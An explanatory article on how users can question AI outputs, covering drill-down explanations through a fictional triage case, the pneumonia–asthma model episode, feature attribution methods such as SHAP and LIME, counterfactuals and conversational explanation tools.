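# Interrogability of AI outputs: when users need to question a result, and what it costs

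## What it means to question an AI output

Interrogability is the degree to which a person can question a particular part of an AI output and get an answer relevant to the decision. The output may be a score, a ranking, a label or a passage of text. Hospitals use such outputs to sort patients by urgency, employers use them to shortlist applicants, and judges use them to estimate whether a defendant would be dangerous if released on bail. A person who has to act on an output, or is affected by it, may doubt one part while accepting the rest.

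Questioning an AI output is a subject of explainable AI, a field that develops ways to show why or how a system produced a specific output from a specific input. The need for explanations is older than the field's name. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). Programs of that generation followed rules written by experts, so a trace of the rules could serve as an explanation. Most current systems derive their rules from data, and the result can be a mass of numerical parameters that nobody can read as reasons. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter on AI in the professions, explains that doctors and lawyers could once review the rules inside such a program, but with more opaque models they have to infer the rules from inputs and outputs.

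### One rating at three depths

Suppose that a 68-year-old man comes to an emergency department with abdominal pain. The triage nurse enters his age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure and temperature, and a model rates him as low urgency. The nurse also knows that he takes a beta-blocker, a drug that keeps the heart rate down. A fast pulse is a common sign of internal bleeding or serious infection, and in this patient the drug may hold the pulse at a normal rate while he bleeds. So the nurse has a specific doubt: did the normal pulse earn him the low rating? (The case and its numbers are fictional.)

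If the output is only a colour, she sees a green tile and can accept the rating or overrule it. Her knowledge of the drug gives her some reason to overrule it, but she doesn't know whether the pulse affected the rating.

If the tile also gives three short reasons (heart rate 76, blood pressure normal, no fever), she can see that the pulse is among the main grounds for the rating. She still cannot tell how much it counted, or whether the model adjusts for the drug. If the pulse mattered least of the three, the rating might be the same without it.

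At the third depth, the nurse can ask questions through the interface. She selects the heart rate and sees that the model estimates a 4% chance of an urgent condition, below the 10% threshold for the next colour up. To see how the model would rate the same man with a fast pulse, she changes the reading from 76 to 112. The estimate rises to 13% and the tile turns amber. The reading of 76 therefore cut the odds by almost three quarters compared with a reading of 112. She asks what would change the rating and learns that any pulse above about 103 would. She also asks whether the calculation included the man's medication and learns that it did not. The green tile depends on the one reading she has reason to distrust, so she moves him up the queue.

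The 13% describes the model rather than the man, since nobody knows what his pulse would be without the drug. Martens and colleagues similarly distinguish between asking why a credit-scoring system refused someone credit and asking why that person is not credit-worthy.

The green tile, with or without its three reasons, is a suggestive display, meaning that it points to something but the user can't question it further. Scores, flags and highlighted words work in the same way. The interface that takes questions offers a drill-down explanation, which the user opens step by step, choosing which part to examine further. Designers use the term progressive disclosure for a screen that starts with a short explanation and gives more detail only on request. The number of available answers is a poor measure of interrogability. A chat window that answered every question with the model's overall accuracy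 would be nearly useless to this nurse, because none of its replies would be about this patient's pulse.

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) proposes that users should be able to "drill down until they are satisfied with their understanding". A complete trace of a large neural network's calculation would be far too complex to understand, and any simplification leaves something out, perhaps the thing that matters. Letting users choose where to go deeper avoids having to guess in advance which details they need. The paper suggests that they could ask why the system did not give some other answer, ask for more detail about a subgroup such as women over 50, call up the training examples that most influenced the result, look for the smallest change that would alter it, or edit the input and see what happens. Editing the input also helps someone who disputes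 the facts, such as a driver who objects that a court has since overturned one of his drink-driving convictions.

The nurse's questions are common ones. *TalkToModel* (2022) presents a system that takes typed questions about a model. The system could parse 30 of the 31 core questions in an existing bank of questions that people ask of AI. The bank includes questions about what the prediction would be if a given feature changed, and how a feature would have to change to produce a different prediction. Other questions, such as how often the model makes mistakes, have the same answer for every patient.

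The nurse wants a local explanation, which covers one output rather than the model's general behavior. Weld compares it to a doctor giving the reasons for one patient's diagnosis without trying to convey all of medicine. A local explanation is usually simpler than a general one because the patient's details are already fixed and only the parts of the model that bear on them need explaining.

### Where the answer comes from

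If the model simply adds up points for each measurement, the interface can read the pulse's contribution directly from the model. Many models are too complicated for that, so a separate method estimates the contribution after the model has produced its output. This is called a post hoc explanation. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that the remedy for one complex system is to add another.

An explanation is faithful when it gives the factors that actually drove the output. Martens and colleagues illustrate the failure with a credit model whose explanation cites "employment stability", a factor the model does not use. At the triage desk, the equivalent would be a line reading "mild pain" under a rating from a model that receives no pain score, and a nurse reading the screen would have no way to notice the error. The Royal Society's briefing *Explainable AI* (2019) warns that a post hoc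 method can appear to match a model's outputs exactly and still misreport how the model reached them, because it draws on different features or omits important ones.

The same gap can exist when a user asks a language model for its reasons. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, point out that the model may generate text that sounds like an account of its reasoning but has no reliable connection to the computation behind the original answer. They add that people do much the same, since psychologists have found that humans often invent plausible reasons for their choices after the fact. We cope by cross-examining each other, for example by changing an assumption or comparing today's answer with yesterday's. Chater and Myers would question AI in the same way, though they grant that a system could pass every such check and still be unreliable. For the nurse, rerunning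 the model with a different pulse gives better evidence than a written explanation of how the pulse mattered, because the rerun at least uses the model that made the rating.

She can still make two kinds of mistake. If the man is bleeding and she accepts the green tile, she has accepted a wrong output (overreliance). If he has constipation and she overrules the tile because of the beta-blocker, she has rejected a correct output (underreliance), and another patient waits longer as a result. Even a faithful drill-down explanation doesn't settle which mistake she is about to make. It has exposed a weak reason for the rating, but the rating could still be correct.

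Each extra layer can reveal an error that isn't visible in the layer above it. Someone also has to build each layer, pay to run it and spend time reading it.

### Who asks

The nurse is a decision-maker, the person who uses the AI output to decide. The patient is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. If he collapses in the waiting room, a later reviewer, perhaps a hospital investigator or a lawyer, will also have questions. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued that asking whether a system is interpretable makes little sense without saying to whom. They sorted the people around a system into six roles, including these three. In their bail example, the judge is the decision-maker, the defendant is the decision subject, and the defendant's lawyers become the examiners, or reviewers, on appeal. The roles can overlap. Tomsett and colleagues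 disagreed among themselves about who the decision-maker is in a medical consultation, because the doctor chooses what to recommend and is responsible for that recommendation, while the patient makes the final decision about treatment.

Decision-makers have the least time, and they mainly ask whether they should do something different now. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a system that blocks suspicious payments and has 200 milliseconds to score a payment and produce the explanation. Its fraud analysts need reasons tied to particular features, which help them override a wrong flag quickly. Compliance officers and regulators instead want a tamper-evident log from which they can reconstruct any single blocking decision afterwards.

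Decision subjects want to know the reasons for a result, sometimes from curiosity and sometimes because they want to change it. A loan applicant may ask what would lower the risk score, and a defendant may suspect discrimination. Their interests can conflict with those of the organisation using the system. Tomsett and colleagues mention the lender who fears that applicants will game a model they understand too well. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) add that companies have a commercial incentive to build useful explanations for the physicians who use their systems, but not for patients. A patient may have weeks to ask about a result but must first know that there is something to ask about. Mansi and colleagues note that people turned down for housing may never learn that an algorithm violated their rights.

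A designer also cannot give patients the nurse's screen without adapting it. According to *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), clinicians typically want to inspect how much each feature contributed, while patients need accessible wording that does not alarm them. An explanation poorly suited to its reader can lead to misplaced reliance even when its evidence is correct.

Later reviewers have the most time to question an output but the most difficulty reconstructing how it was produced. *Shaping Our Tools* observes that this kind of model can change, so the same person may get a different result on a different date. A reviewer who reruns the triage model in the spring may therefore be testing a different version from the one that rated the man in the autumn, and needs a record of the original input and output. Even reviewers who have the relevant documents may not understand them. Mansi and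 colleagues cite research on public defenders who had performance evaluations of forensic software but still struggled to build a case against it, partly because they found it hard to understand how such tools are developed and used. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that IEEE P7001, an engineering standard on transparency, treats accident investigators as one group and lawyers and expert witnesses as another.

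Developers also question models. According to *GFGE* (2026), a framework for comparing explanation methods, they examine data quality and model structure. This is a different task, with no patient waiting for the answer.

### Neighbouring terms

"Interrogability" has no settled definition in the literature, though the verb "interrogate" is easier to find. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, note that much current AI is static, in the sense that people cannot interactively interrogate its decisions. Other writers use different terms for overlapping ideas. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) uses "intervenability" to cover, among other things, altering a system's parameters to explore what-if questions. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, treats questioning as part of accountability, which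 requires a forum that can request information about an action, discuss it and impose a sanction. The nurse can request information and, to a small extent, discuss the action, but cannot impose a sanction.

The established terms are hardly more consistent. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency, ties explainability to the mechanisms underlying a system's operation and interpretability to what the output means in its intended use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) nearly swaps them. It uses explainability to mean explanation for ordinary people, such as telling a patient the reason for a diagnosis, and describes interpretability as often technical work. The underlying distinctions are still worth keeping, whichever labels are used.

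Transparency means that information about the system is available. The hospital could publish the triage model's training data, error rates and list of inputs. A nurse who had read all of it would know that medication is not an input, but not how this man's pulse affected this rating.

Interpretability, in the Royal Society's sense, means that people can understand how a model works. A score that adds up points is easy to understand, but a nurse who sees only the colour it produces cannot question it. Users can partly question a neural network that nobody understands if it has a what-if box, which lets them change the inputs and see how the output changes.

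Contestability is the ability of a person subject to a decision to challenge it and have it reconsidered. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI Ethics Framework. The submitters agreed that contestability protects individuals but disagreed about what it consists of. Lyons and colleagues argue that it requires more than an explanation, because the person also needs a channel for the challenge and a process for reviewing the decision. Walmsley, in *AI and the Value of Transparency*, argues that people can have the means to challenge an output even when nobody can understand how the system arrived at it. The man with abdominal pain could obtain a second assessment from a hospital where nobody understands the model. Even an excellent what-if screen at the nurse's desk would not, by itself, give him the right to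 one.

Some authors draw the boundary elsewhere. Alfrink and colleagues extend contestability to human intervention during a system's design and development. *Shaping Our Tools* uses "contestability" for questioning that happens inside the system while a professional works with it, as distinct from appeals and other procedures outside it. Baroness Hamwee, who chaired a House of Lords committee on technology in the justice system, asked for both, saying that human decision-makers must know "how to question the tools they are using and how to challenge their outcome" (reported in AIhub's *New technologies in the justice system*, 2022).

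## Why users need to examine the part they doubt

### Facts outside the model

People who use AI outputs often know something relevant that the model does not include, as the triage nurse knew about the beta-blocker. To use such a fact well, they need to find out whether the output already takes it into account.

Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance that a patient will be back in hospital within a month of going home (the numbers are invented). His doctor knows that he lives alone, and that living alone triples the odds of readmission among otherwise similar patients. If the model didn't take this into account, the doctor should triple the odds from 1 to 9 (10%) to 3 to 9 (25%). If it did, the right figure is still 10%, and tripling would count the same fact twice. A doctor who can't find out whether the model used this fact has to guess, and an estimate halfway between 10% and 25% would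 be wrong in either case.

People seem to be bad at judging how much to rely on an algorithm. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites a finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that people rely on an algorithm too much when their own insight is more valuable and too little when it is less valuable. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) cites further work by the same group in which making the algorithm's features transparent reduced this bias.

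A printed list of inputs provides some of that transparency without any questioning. If living alone is not on the list, the doctor knows that the model did not use it directly. But age and previous admissions may partly stand in for it, in which case the correct estimate lies between 10% and 25%. If living alone is on the list, the model may still have given it too little weight for this patient. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses the philosopher Krishnan's suggestion that people can reconcile their own judgment with an AI output as long as they know which features the system considered. Buijsman thinks this unlikely, because people's decisions improved little or not at all in studies that showed them how much each feature counted. These studies also give reason to doubt that a more detailed breakdown would solve the problem.

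Users can also misjudge the value of what they know. Guo and Spiess cite a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which many judges did worse when they overrode an algorithm's recommendations.

### Accurate on average, wrong for one group

A model's overall accuracy can hide a group for which it is usually wrong. Suppose a model is right for only 40% of patients in a group that makes up 5% of the total, and for 95% of all other patients. It is still right for about 92% of patients overall. A doctor who recognises that her patient belongs to the group has good reason to doubt an output that the overall accuracy would lead her to trust.

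*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The score is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk of death to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

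Another of the methods produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. They may also have reached care sooner, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Asthmatics are at much higher risk without intensive care, and a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have denied it to them.

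The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but rejected the networks because nobody could inspect them for other errors. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network could then treat pregnancy as protective. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model also counted asthma as lowering the risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

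Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets, covering 14,199 patients. The model has a separate curve for each feature, showing how risk changes with its value, and a few extra terms for pairs of features such as age and cancer. It adds up a patient's scores on these curves and terms to make a prediction. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two similar patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Readability did not reduce accuracy here, since the model was the most accurate of the five they compared, scoring 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression.

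Reading the model exposed a problem with the data as well. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, either because nobody had measured it or because staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A doctor who saw "heart rate" on a list of inputs would have had no reason to suspect that pulses of 60 and 110 were both recorded as zero.

Researchers found the asthma rule by reading a whole model before any hospital used it, not by questioning one patient's rating. Finding a fault this way protects every patient at once. Reading the whole model is practical when it has 56 terms, as the newer pneumonia model does. When Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model had more than 4,000 terms, so they examined its predictions for three patients instead. They note that often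 fewer than 100 terms are relevant to any one patient.

In a model of that size, reviewers are likely to miss some errors, and users' questions give the hospital another chance to catch them. A doctor who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could change "asthma" from yes to no and see the estimated risk go up. But she would have to think to try it, and her discovery would help other patients only if she reported it.

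Ordinary testing would probably have missed the asthma problem. Developers usually test a model on patients they have held back from the same dataset, and the asthmatics among those patients had received intensive care too, so their low ratings would have looked correct. According to Buijsman, Krishnan argues that developers can identify bias by examining how outcomes are distributed, without any explanation of the model. That works for many biases, but in this case the outcomes were misleading, and seeing why required knowledge of hospital practice.

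### Choosing the next question

Whoever writes a fixed explanation has to guess what its readers will doubt. An algorithm can reduce this guesswork by choosing different details for each case. Guo and Spiess modelled an algorithm that has every detail of a case and passes a few to the person deciding. They simulated this with 44 characteristics of each of about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. When the algorithm could pass on only ten details, choosing them separately for each home cut the loss, a measure of how far off the resulting judgments were, by more than half compared with a fixed set. The ten chosen details also did better than all 43 characteristics other than price, because an accurate detail can mislead more than it helps.

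The simulation had no human participants, and its result supports tailoring the explanation to the case more than letting users question it. A suggestive display, where an algorithm chooses what to show, could show the ten details. But the algorithm can only use the record, so it has no basis for picking a detail that matters because of something the user has just noticed about the patient.

Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which is about detecting AI-written essays, gives a mathematical argument for letting people ask questions. A detector examines a finished text, whereas a teacher can question the student about it. If a human and an AI are equally likely to have written the essay, the lowest possible error rate in telling which one did is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, or total variation, measures how different the two possible sources are. It is 1 if no text could come from both, and 0 if both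 are equally likely to produce any given text, in which case no one can do better than a coin toss.

The detector can use only the differences that remain in the finished text. The teacher can ask questions that a human and a machine would answer differently, which increases TV and lowers the error rate. She can also choose each question after hearing the last answer. This can't worsen the best result she could get from a given number of questions, because she could still follow a list drawn up in advance. The same reasoning applies to someone trying to tell a sound output from a faulty one. However, it assumes the best possible questioner, and a tired nurse may do better with an expert's list than with her own questions.

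The benefit can be large in an ideal case. Suppose an output comes from a calculation with 64 steps, each using the result of the step before, and exactly one step is faulty. Checking the steps one at a time can take 64 checks. A questioner can instead ask for the result after step 32 and check it. If it is right, the fault is in steps 33 to 64; otherwise, it is in steps 1 to 32. Each further question halves the remaining range, so six questions are enough to find the fault (2⁶ = 64). A fixed explanation that gave six intermediate results, spaced as evenly as possible, would still leave the user nine or ten steps to search.

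This assumes that every answer is truthful and that a single fault sits in one identifiable place. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all six are right only 53% of the time, and one wrong answer is enough to lead the user to the wrong step. If there are two faults, she finds the earlier one and may stop there. She also has to judge whether each intermediate result is correct, which may take longer than checking a single step.

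Many AI outputs do not come from a readable sequence of steps. The readable pneumonia model adds its terms together, and its asthma error came from how hospitals treated patients, not from an arithmetic mistake. Most users will probably save much less than the ideal case suggests.

### The questions people ask

Researchers have studied which questions an explanation needs to answer. Lim and Dey asked crowdworkers what they would want to know about context-aware applications, which adjust to their users' circumstances. They sorted the replies into types that included why, why not, what if, how the system works, how certain it is and how to control it. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) adapted this work to machine learning and listed nine categories of question. The examples below apply them to a pneumonia patient with asthma.

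| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Why | Why did the model rate her as low risk? |
| Why not | Why didn't it rate her as high risk? |
| What if | What would the rating be if she did not have asthma? |
| How to be that | What is the smallest change that would make her high risk? |
| How to still be this | How high could her temperature go before the rating changed? |
| How | How does the model use age in general? |
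| Input | Which patients did the training data include? |
| Output | Does "risk" mean the risk with hospital treatment or without it? |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong about patients over 80? |

The first five questions need a local explanation, while a good document could answer the other four. The question about what "risk" means is the most relevant to the asthma problem, and it needs no drill-down explanation. Some questions could belong to either group. A doctor who asks how sure the model is may want its general error rate or its confidence in this one rating. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) later matched typical questions to techniques that can answer them.

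Liao and colleagues developed their list from existing research and interviews with 20 designers at IBM. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) notes that these interviews drew on the designers' past experience of what users needed and did not involve applying an AI system directly. People affected by a system may have other priorities. For *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed 24 people, recruited through a job agency and an apartment complex where most residents were retired. Each participant asked questions about an employment prediction algorithm or a health-monitoring wristband, then decided whether it should be adopted. Those who thought the system very risky wanted to know why an institution would introduce it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. A what-if screen can't answer a question about an institution's motives.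 Participants became more confident after hearing the answers but had difficulty judging how much they had understood.

Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Questions*, quote an IBM interviewee who worked on clinical systems and said doctors needed "more discussions about the output, rather than how you get there". Fischer and colleagues suggest that doctors may care less about how the model works than about whether the data are up to date or whether everyone has overlooked another possibility. They propose a system that puts such questions to the decision-maker. In an experiment they cite, people judged the logic of an explanation more accurately when it was phrased as a question ("If the patient has this symptom, does it necessarily mean they have this condition?") than when it was phrased as a statement.

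### Whether validated accuracy is enough

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to demand explanations, and that people may use a system they cannot understand, even for important decisions, if it has proved reliable enough. Buijsman, who disagrees, identifies A. J. London's 2019 argument about medicine as a leading example. Doctors often know that a treatment works before anyone can explain why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although how it works is still uncertain.

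Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because its staff can follow the reasoning may miss diagnoses, and that reasoning may also turn out to be wrong.

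Some supporters of this view require more than a high test score. Buijsman reports that Durán and Jongsma also require expert knowledge to support the connection between a system's output and the decision. A program that inferred criminality from photographs of faces would fail this requirement even if it did well in a test, because experts do not regard facial structure as a reliable sign of criminality.

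One reply to the asthma case is that the low rating correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and the error was using it to decide who needed that care. On this view, hospitals should use a model only for the decision on which someone has validated it, ideally in a trial against standard practice. Reading the rules revealed the problem in advance. A trial of pneumonia admissions might well have revealed it too, but possibly only after some asthmatics had been harmed.

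Buijsman's main objection is that a person usually makes the final decision after seeing the AI output, so the system's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the decision. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those without AI help were right 55.5% of the time. Those who saw the outputs of a system that was 86% accurate were right only 53.9% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with it. Telling people how accurate a system is may not help much. In a study by Yin and colleagues, participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

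A more accurate AI system can lead its users to make worse decisions. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, spent less time and made fewer clicks.

These results weaken the comparison with drugs, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients, while an accuracy test measures only the model's output. The two sides disagree less about trials that measure the final outcome. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results in practice than an explainable one, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

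The experiments are much weaker evidence that explanations solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have done little to improve how people rely on AI. He blames the methods themselves, because people who saw the explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do and so probably didn't understand it. In a few studies he cites, explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check did reduce overreliance. If he is right, the nurse needs an answer that helps her test the rating, not just more information about the model.

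Buijsman also argues that organisations need reasons in order to correct their mistakes. Someone who objects to a decision may accept all the facts and dispute only how the system combined them. That person can't work out what to argue against from the data and the error rates. Developers face a similar difficulty when they try to keep a mistake from happening again, although Buijsman concedes that knowing the cause doesn't always let them fix it.

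He proposes changing AI's role in the decision so that people can explain the result without explaining the model. One system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce uncertainty. Doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they already know how to interpret. In another of his examples, a health insurer uses a model to approve some claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. Customers can then ask the employee who rejected their claim for the reasons.

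## How drill-down explanations are produced, and where they mislead

A drill-down interface usually combines several methods, because no single one can answer everything users ask. Some look inside the model, others rerun it with altered inputs, and others search old cases or documents. An explanation can mislead because the method behind it only approximates the model, or because the reader mistakes the answer to one question for the answer to another.

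### Models that explain themselves

Some models serve as their own explanation. A point score might give an emergency patient 2 points for being over 65, 3 for low blood pressure and 1 for a fast pulse, and rate anyone with 4 or more as urgent. A nurse who opens a score of 5 sees 2 points for age and 3 for low blood pressure, and can work out that the patient would fall below the threshold without those 3 points. This breakdown is faithful because it is the calculation that produced the score. Additive models, such as the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, also add up a contribution from each input, but they read it from a curve instead of assigning fixed points.

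Readers can still misinterpret these explanations. Many of these models add up contributions to the logarithm of the odds, so each feature multiplies the odds instead of adding a fixed number of percentage points. A feature that triples the odds raises a 1% risk to about 3%, but a 25% risk to 50%. The weights can also mislead when two inputs rise and fall together, as age and previous admissions often do. The fitting procedure can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the predictions, so a small weight on age doesn't show that age is medically unimportant.

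Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, use a fictional law school to show how a readable model can be less accurate than an opaque one. They invented 150 applicants, each with an admission test score and an undergraduate grade average, and fitted two models to pick out those worth admitting. A linear model, which takes a weighted sum of the two numbers, got 9 applicants wrong, and a small neural network got 6 wrong. With the linear model, a rejected applicant can work out exactly which combinations of score and grades would get her in. The network passes the two numbers through more than a dozen intermediate units, so it is hard to describe how much either one counted. Babic and Cohen think institutions should face this trade-off openly rather than choose the opaque model and then attach an explanation to it. The trade-off doesn't always arise, as the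 readable pneumonia model showed.

### Dividing an output among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. According to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, post hoc methods currently dominate clinical AI, and two of the best known, SHAP and LIME, use feature attribution.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 10% when it has neither his age nor his blood pressure, 20% with his age alone, 25% with his blood pressure alone, and 45% with both. The two features together add 35 percentage points. If age comes first, it adds 10 points (from 10% to 20%). If it comes second, it adds 20 (from 25% to 45%). The average, 15 points, is the Shapley value for age. Blood pressure adds 15 points if it comes first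 and 25 if it comes second, so its value is 20.

The general formula for feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in the set, and *v(S)* is the model's estimate from those features alone. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two features, it is always ½. The second bracket is how much adding feature *i* to *S* changes the model's estimate.

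The shares always add up to the full change in the estimate, here 15 + 20 = 35. Age's share is 15 points, but removing age lowers the estimate by 20 points, from 45% to 25%. The two numbers differ because the two features add 10 points more together than separately, and the method splits those extra points equally between them.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other people and averages the results. The answer depends on who those people are. An age of 68 may add little to a patient's risk compared with other emergency patients, but a lot compared with the whole population. Filling gaps can also create impossible patients, such as a newborn with a pensioner's medical history. Exact calculation needs an estimate for every subset of features, which means 4 for two features and more than a million for 20, so software usually works from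 a sample of subsets.

LIME builds a small readable model that imitates the original in the neighbourhood of one case. The software makes many altered copies of the case, runs each through the original model and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real case. It looks for the formula *g* that minimises:

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

In this expression *f* is the original model, *z* is an altered copy, *π(z)* is its closeness to the real case, and *Ω(g)* is a penalty for complexity. The weights in the selected formula are the explanation. Babic and Cohen point out that mathematics does not determine how to measure closeness or how heavily to penalise complexity. Somebody has to choose, and a different choice can give the same patient a different explanation.

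For images, the attribution is usually a heat map that highlights the regions with the most influence on the output. The map doesn't show which feature of a region influenced the model. If it highlights part of a chest X-ray, the model could have responded to fluid in the lung, the outline of the heart, or a texture that the scanner produced.

### Changing the input

Repeating the triage nurse's what-if query across the whole range of pulses produces an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how the output for one patient changes as a single feature varies and the others stay fixed. Neither the query nor the curve uses a second model. Both can mislead when the fixed values are implausible in combination with the new one. A pulse of 180 in a patient whose other readings are typical of sleep may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's estimate for such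 a patient is unreliable.

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software searches for the altered case x′ that has a different output and the smallest distance d(x, x′) from the real case x. The nurse got this kind of explanation when she learned that any pulse above about 103 would turn the tile amber. When there are many features, the software needs a search strategy. The growing-spheres method, for example, tries random points at increasing distances from the real case until it finds one with a different output.

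The answer depends on how the designer measures distance. Suppose a lender approves applicants if their income in thousands of pounds, plus five times their years in their current job, is at least 60. Someone who earns £40,000 and has two years in the job scores 50. Either another £10,000 or another two years would be enough. Which change is smaller depends on how many pounds the designer treats as equal to a year. The search may also return an impossible change, such as becoming younger, unless the designer rules it out. Even good advice applies only to the current model, which the lender may replace before the applicant has worked two more years.

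### Past cases and source passages

Doctors and lawyers often reason from earlier cases, and an interface can find similar ones. The software measures how much the current patient's record differs from each stored record, then shows the closest matches and what happened to those patients. The nurse might learn that 1 of the 20 most similar patients needed urgent treatment. This is evidence about patients rather than the model, so she can use it to check the rating. The evidence is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%.

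The software can compare patients only on what the hospital recorded, so if the records leave out beta-blockers, it cannot look for patients who took them. Past outcomes also reflect past treatment, so a search of the old pneumonia records would reproduce the asthma error. And the model may not have used the nearest cases to produce its rating. Some models average the nearest past cases to produce their output, which makes those cases a faithful explanation. With a neural network, they are only patients who resemble this one by a measure the designer picked.

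When the output is text, such as a summary of a patient's record, the user may doubt a single sentence, so an interface can link each claim to a passage in the source. Some systems retrieve passages first and have a language model write from them, while others write first and search for support afterwards. A passage found afterwards may not have influenced the sentence, but this matters less than it does with feature attribution, because the user can read the passage and judge whether it supports the claim.

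These links also fail, and usually only a reader who follows them will notice. The linked passage may cover the right subject without supporting the claim, or it may be out of date. A summary that reports no history of stomach ulcers could link to a note from 2019 and miss one from 2024 that records an ulcer. Claims that something never happened are the hardest to support, because no single passage can establish them.

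### Asking in words

All these methods require the user to pick the right tool, but a conversational interface picks it for them. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes how one such system turns a typed question into an answer.

A language model first translates the question into a command in a small programming language. If a user asks what would happen if patients over 30 had a body mass index 10 points higher, the command selects those patients, adds 10 to the index and runs the diabetes model again. In Slack and colleagues' example, the proportion of them that the model classes as diabetic rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. The software then puts the numbers into a prewritten sentence, so the language model cannot invent a figure. For follow-up questions such as "what about them?",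 a separate command looks up the group from the previous question.

To prepare the system for a new dataset, the software inserts the dataset's feature names into stock questions, producing 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands to train the translator. Slack and colleagues tested the translator on questions that crowdworkers had rephrased. The best version produced exactly the right command for 64% to 77% of them, depending on the dataset. That version was a small language model by current standards, so these figures are a poor guide to how a system built today would perform. The type of error still matters, because when a question is mistranslated, the user receives a correct answer to a different question. TalkToModel's replies name the group and the change they refer to, so a careful reader has a chance to notice the mismatch.

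TalkToModel also chooses between attribution methods. It runs one version of SHAP, and LIME with four neighbourhood sizes, then adds random noise to the features that each ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. If a ranking is right, disturbing its top features should change the output a lot. The system shows the user the ranking that does best on this test, though all five may be poor.

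In a trial with 45 healthcare workers, participants answered questions about a diabetes model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. They got 91.8% of their completed answers right with TalkToModel, a conversational interface, and 66.1% with a point-and-click dashboard. Across these participants and 13 machine-learning specialists, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient, which required them to find the right tab, switch to local explanations and sort the results. The trial shows that conversation makes a model easier to query, but participants did not have to make any decisions about patients.

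Newer systems give a general-purpose language model a set of explanation tools to call. In *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), the language model interprets the question and selects a tool, and ordinary code runs the tool on the model being explained, so the numbers come from that model. The language model also words the reply, for which TalkToModel used templates, so it could still misdescribe those numbers.

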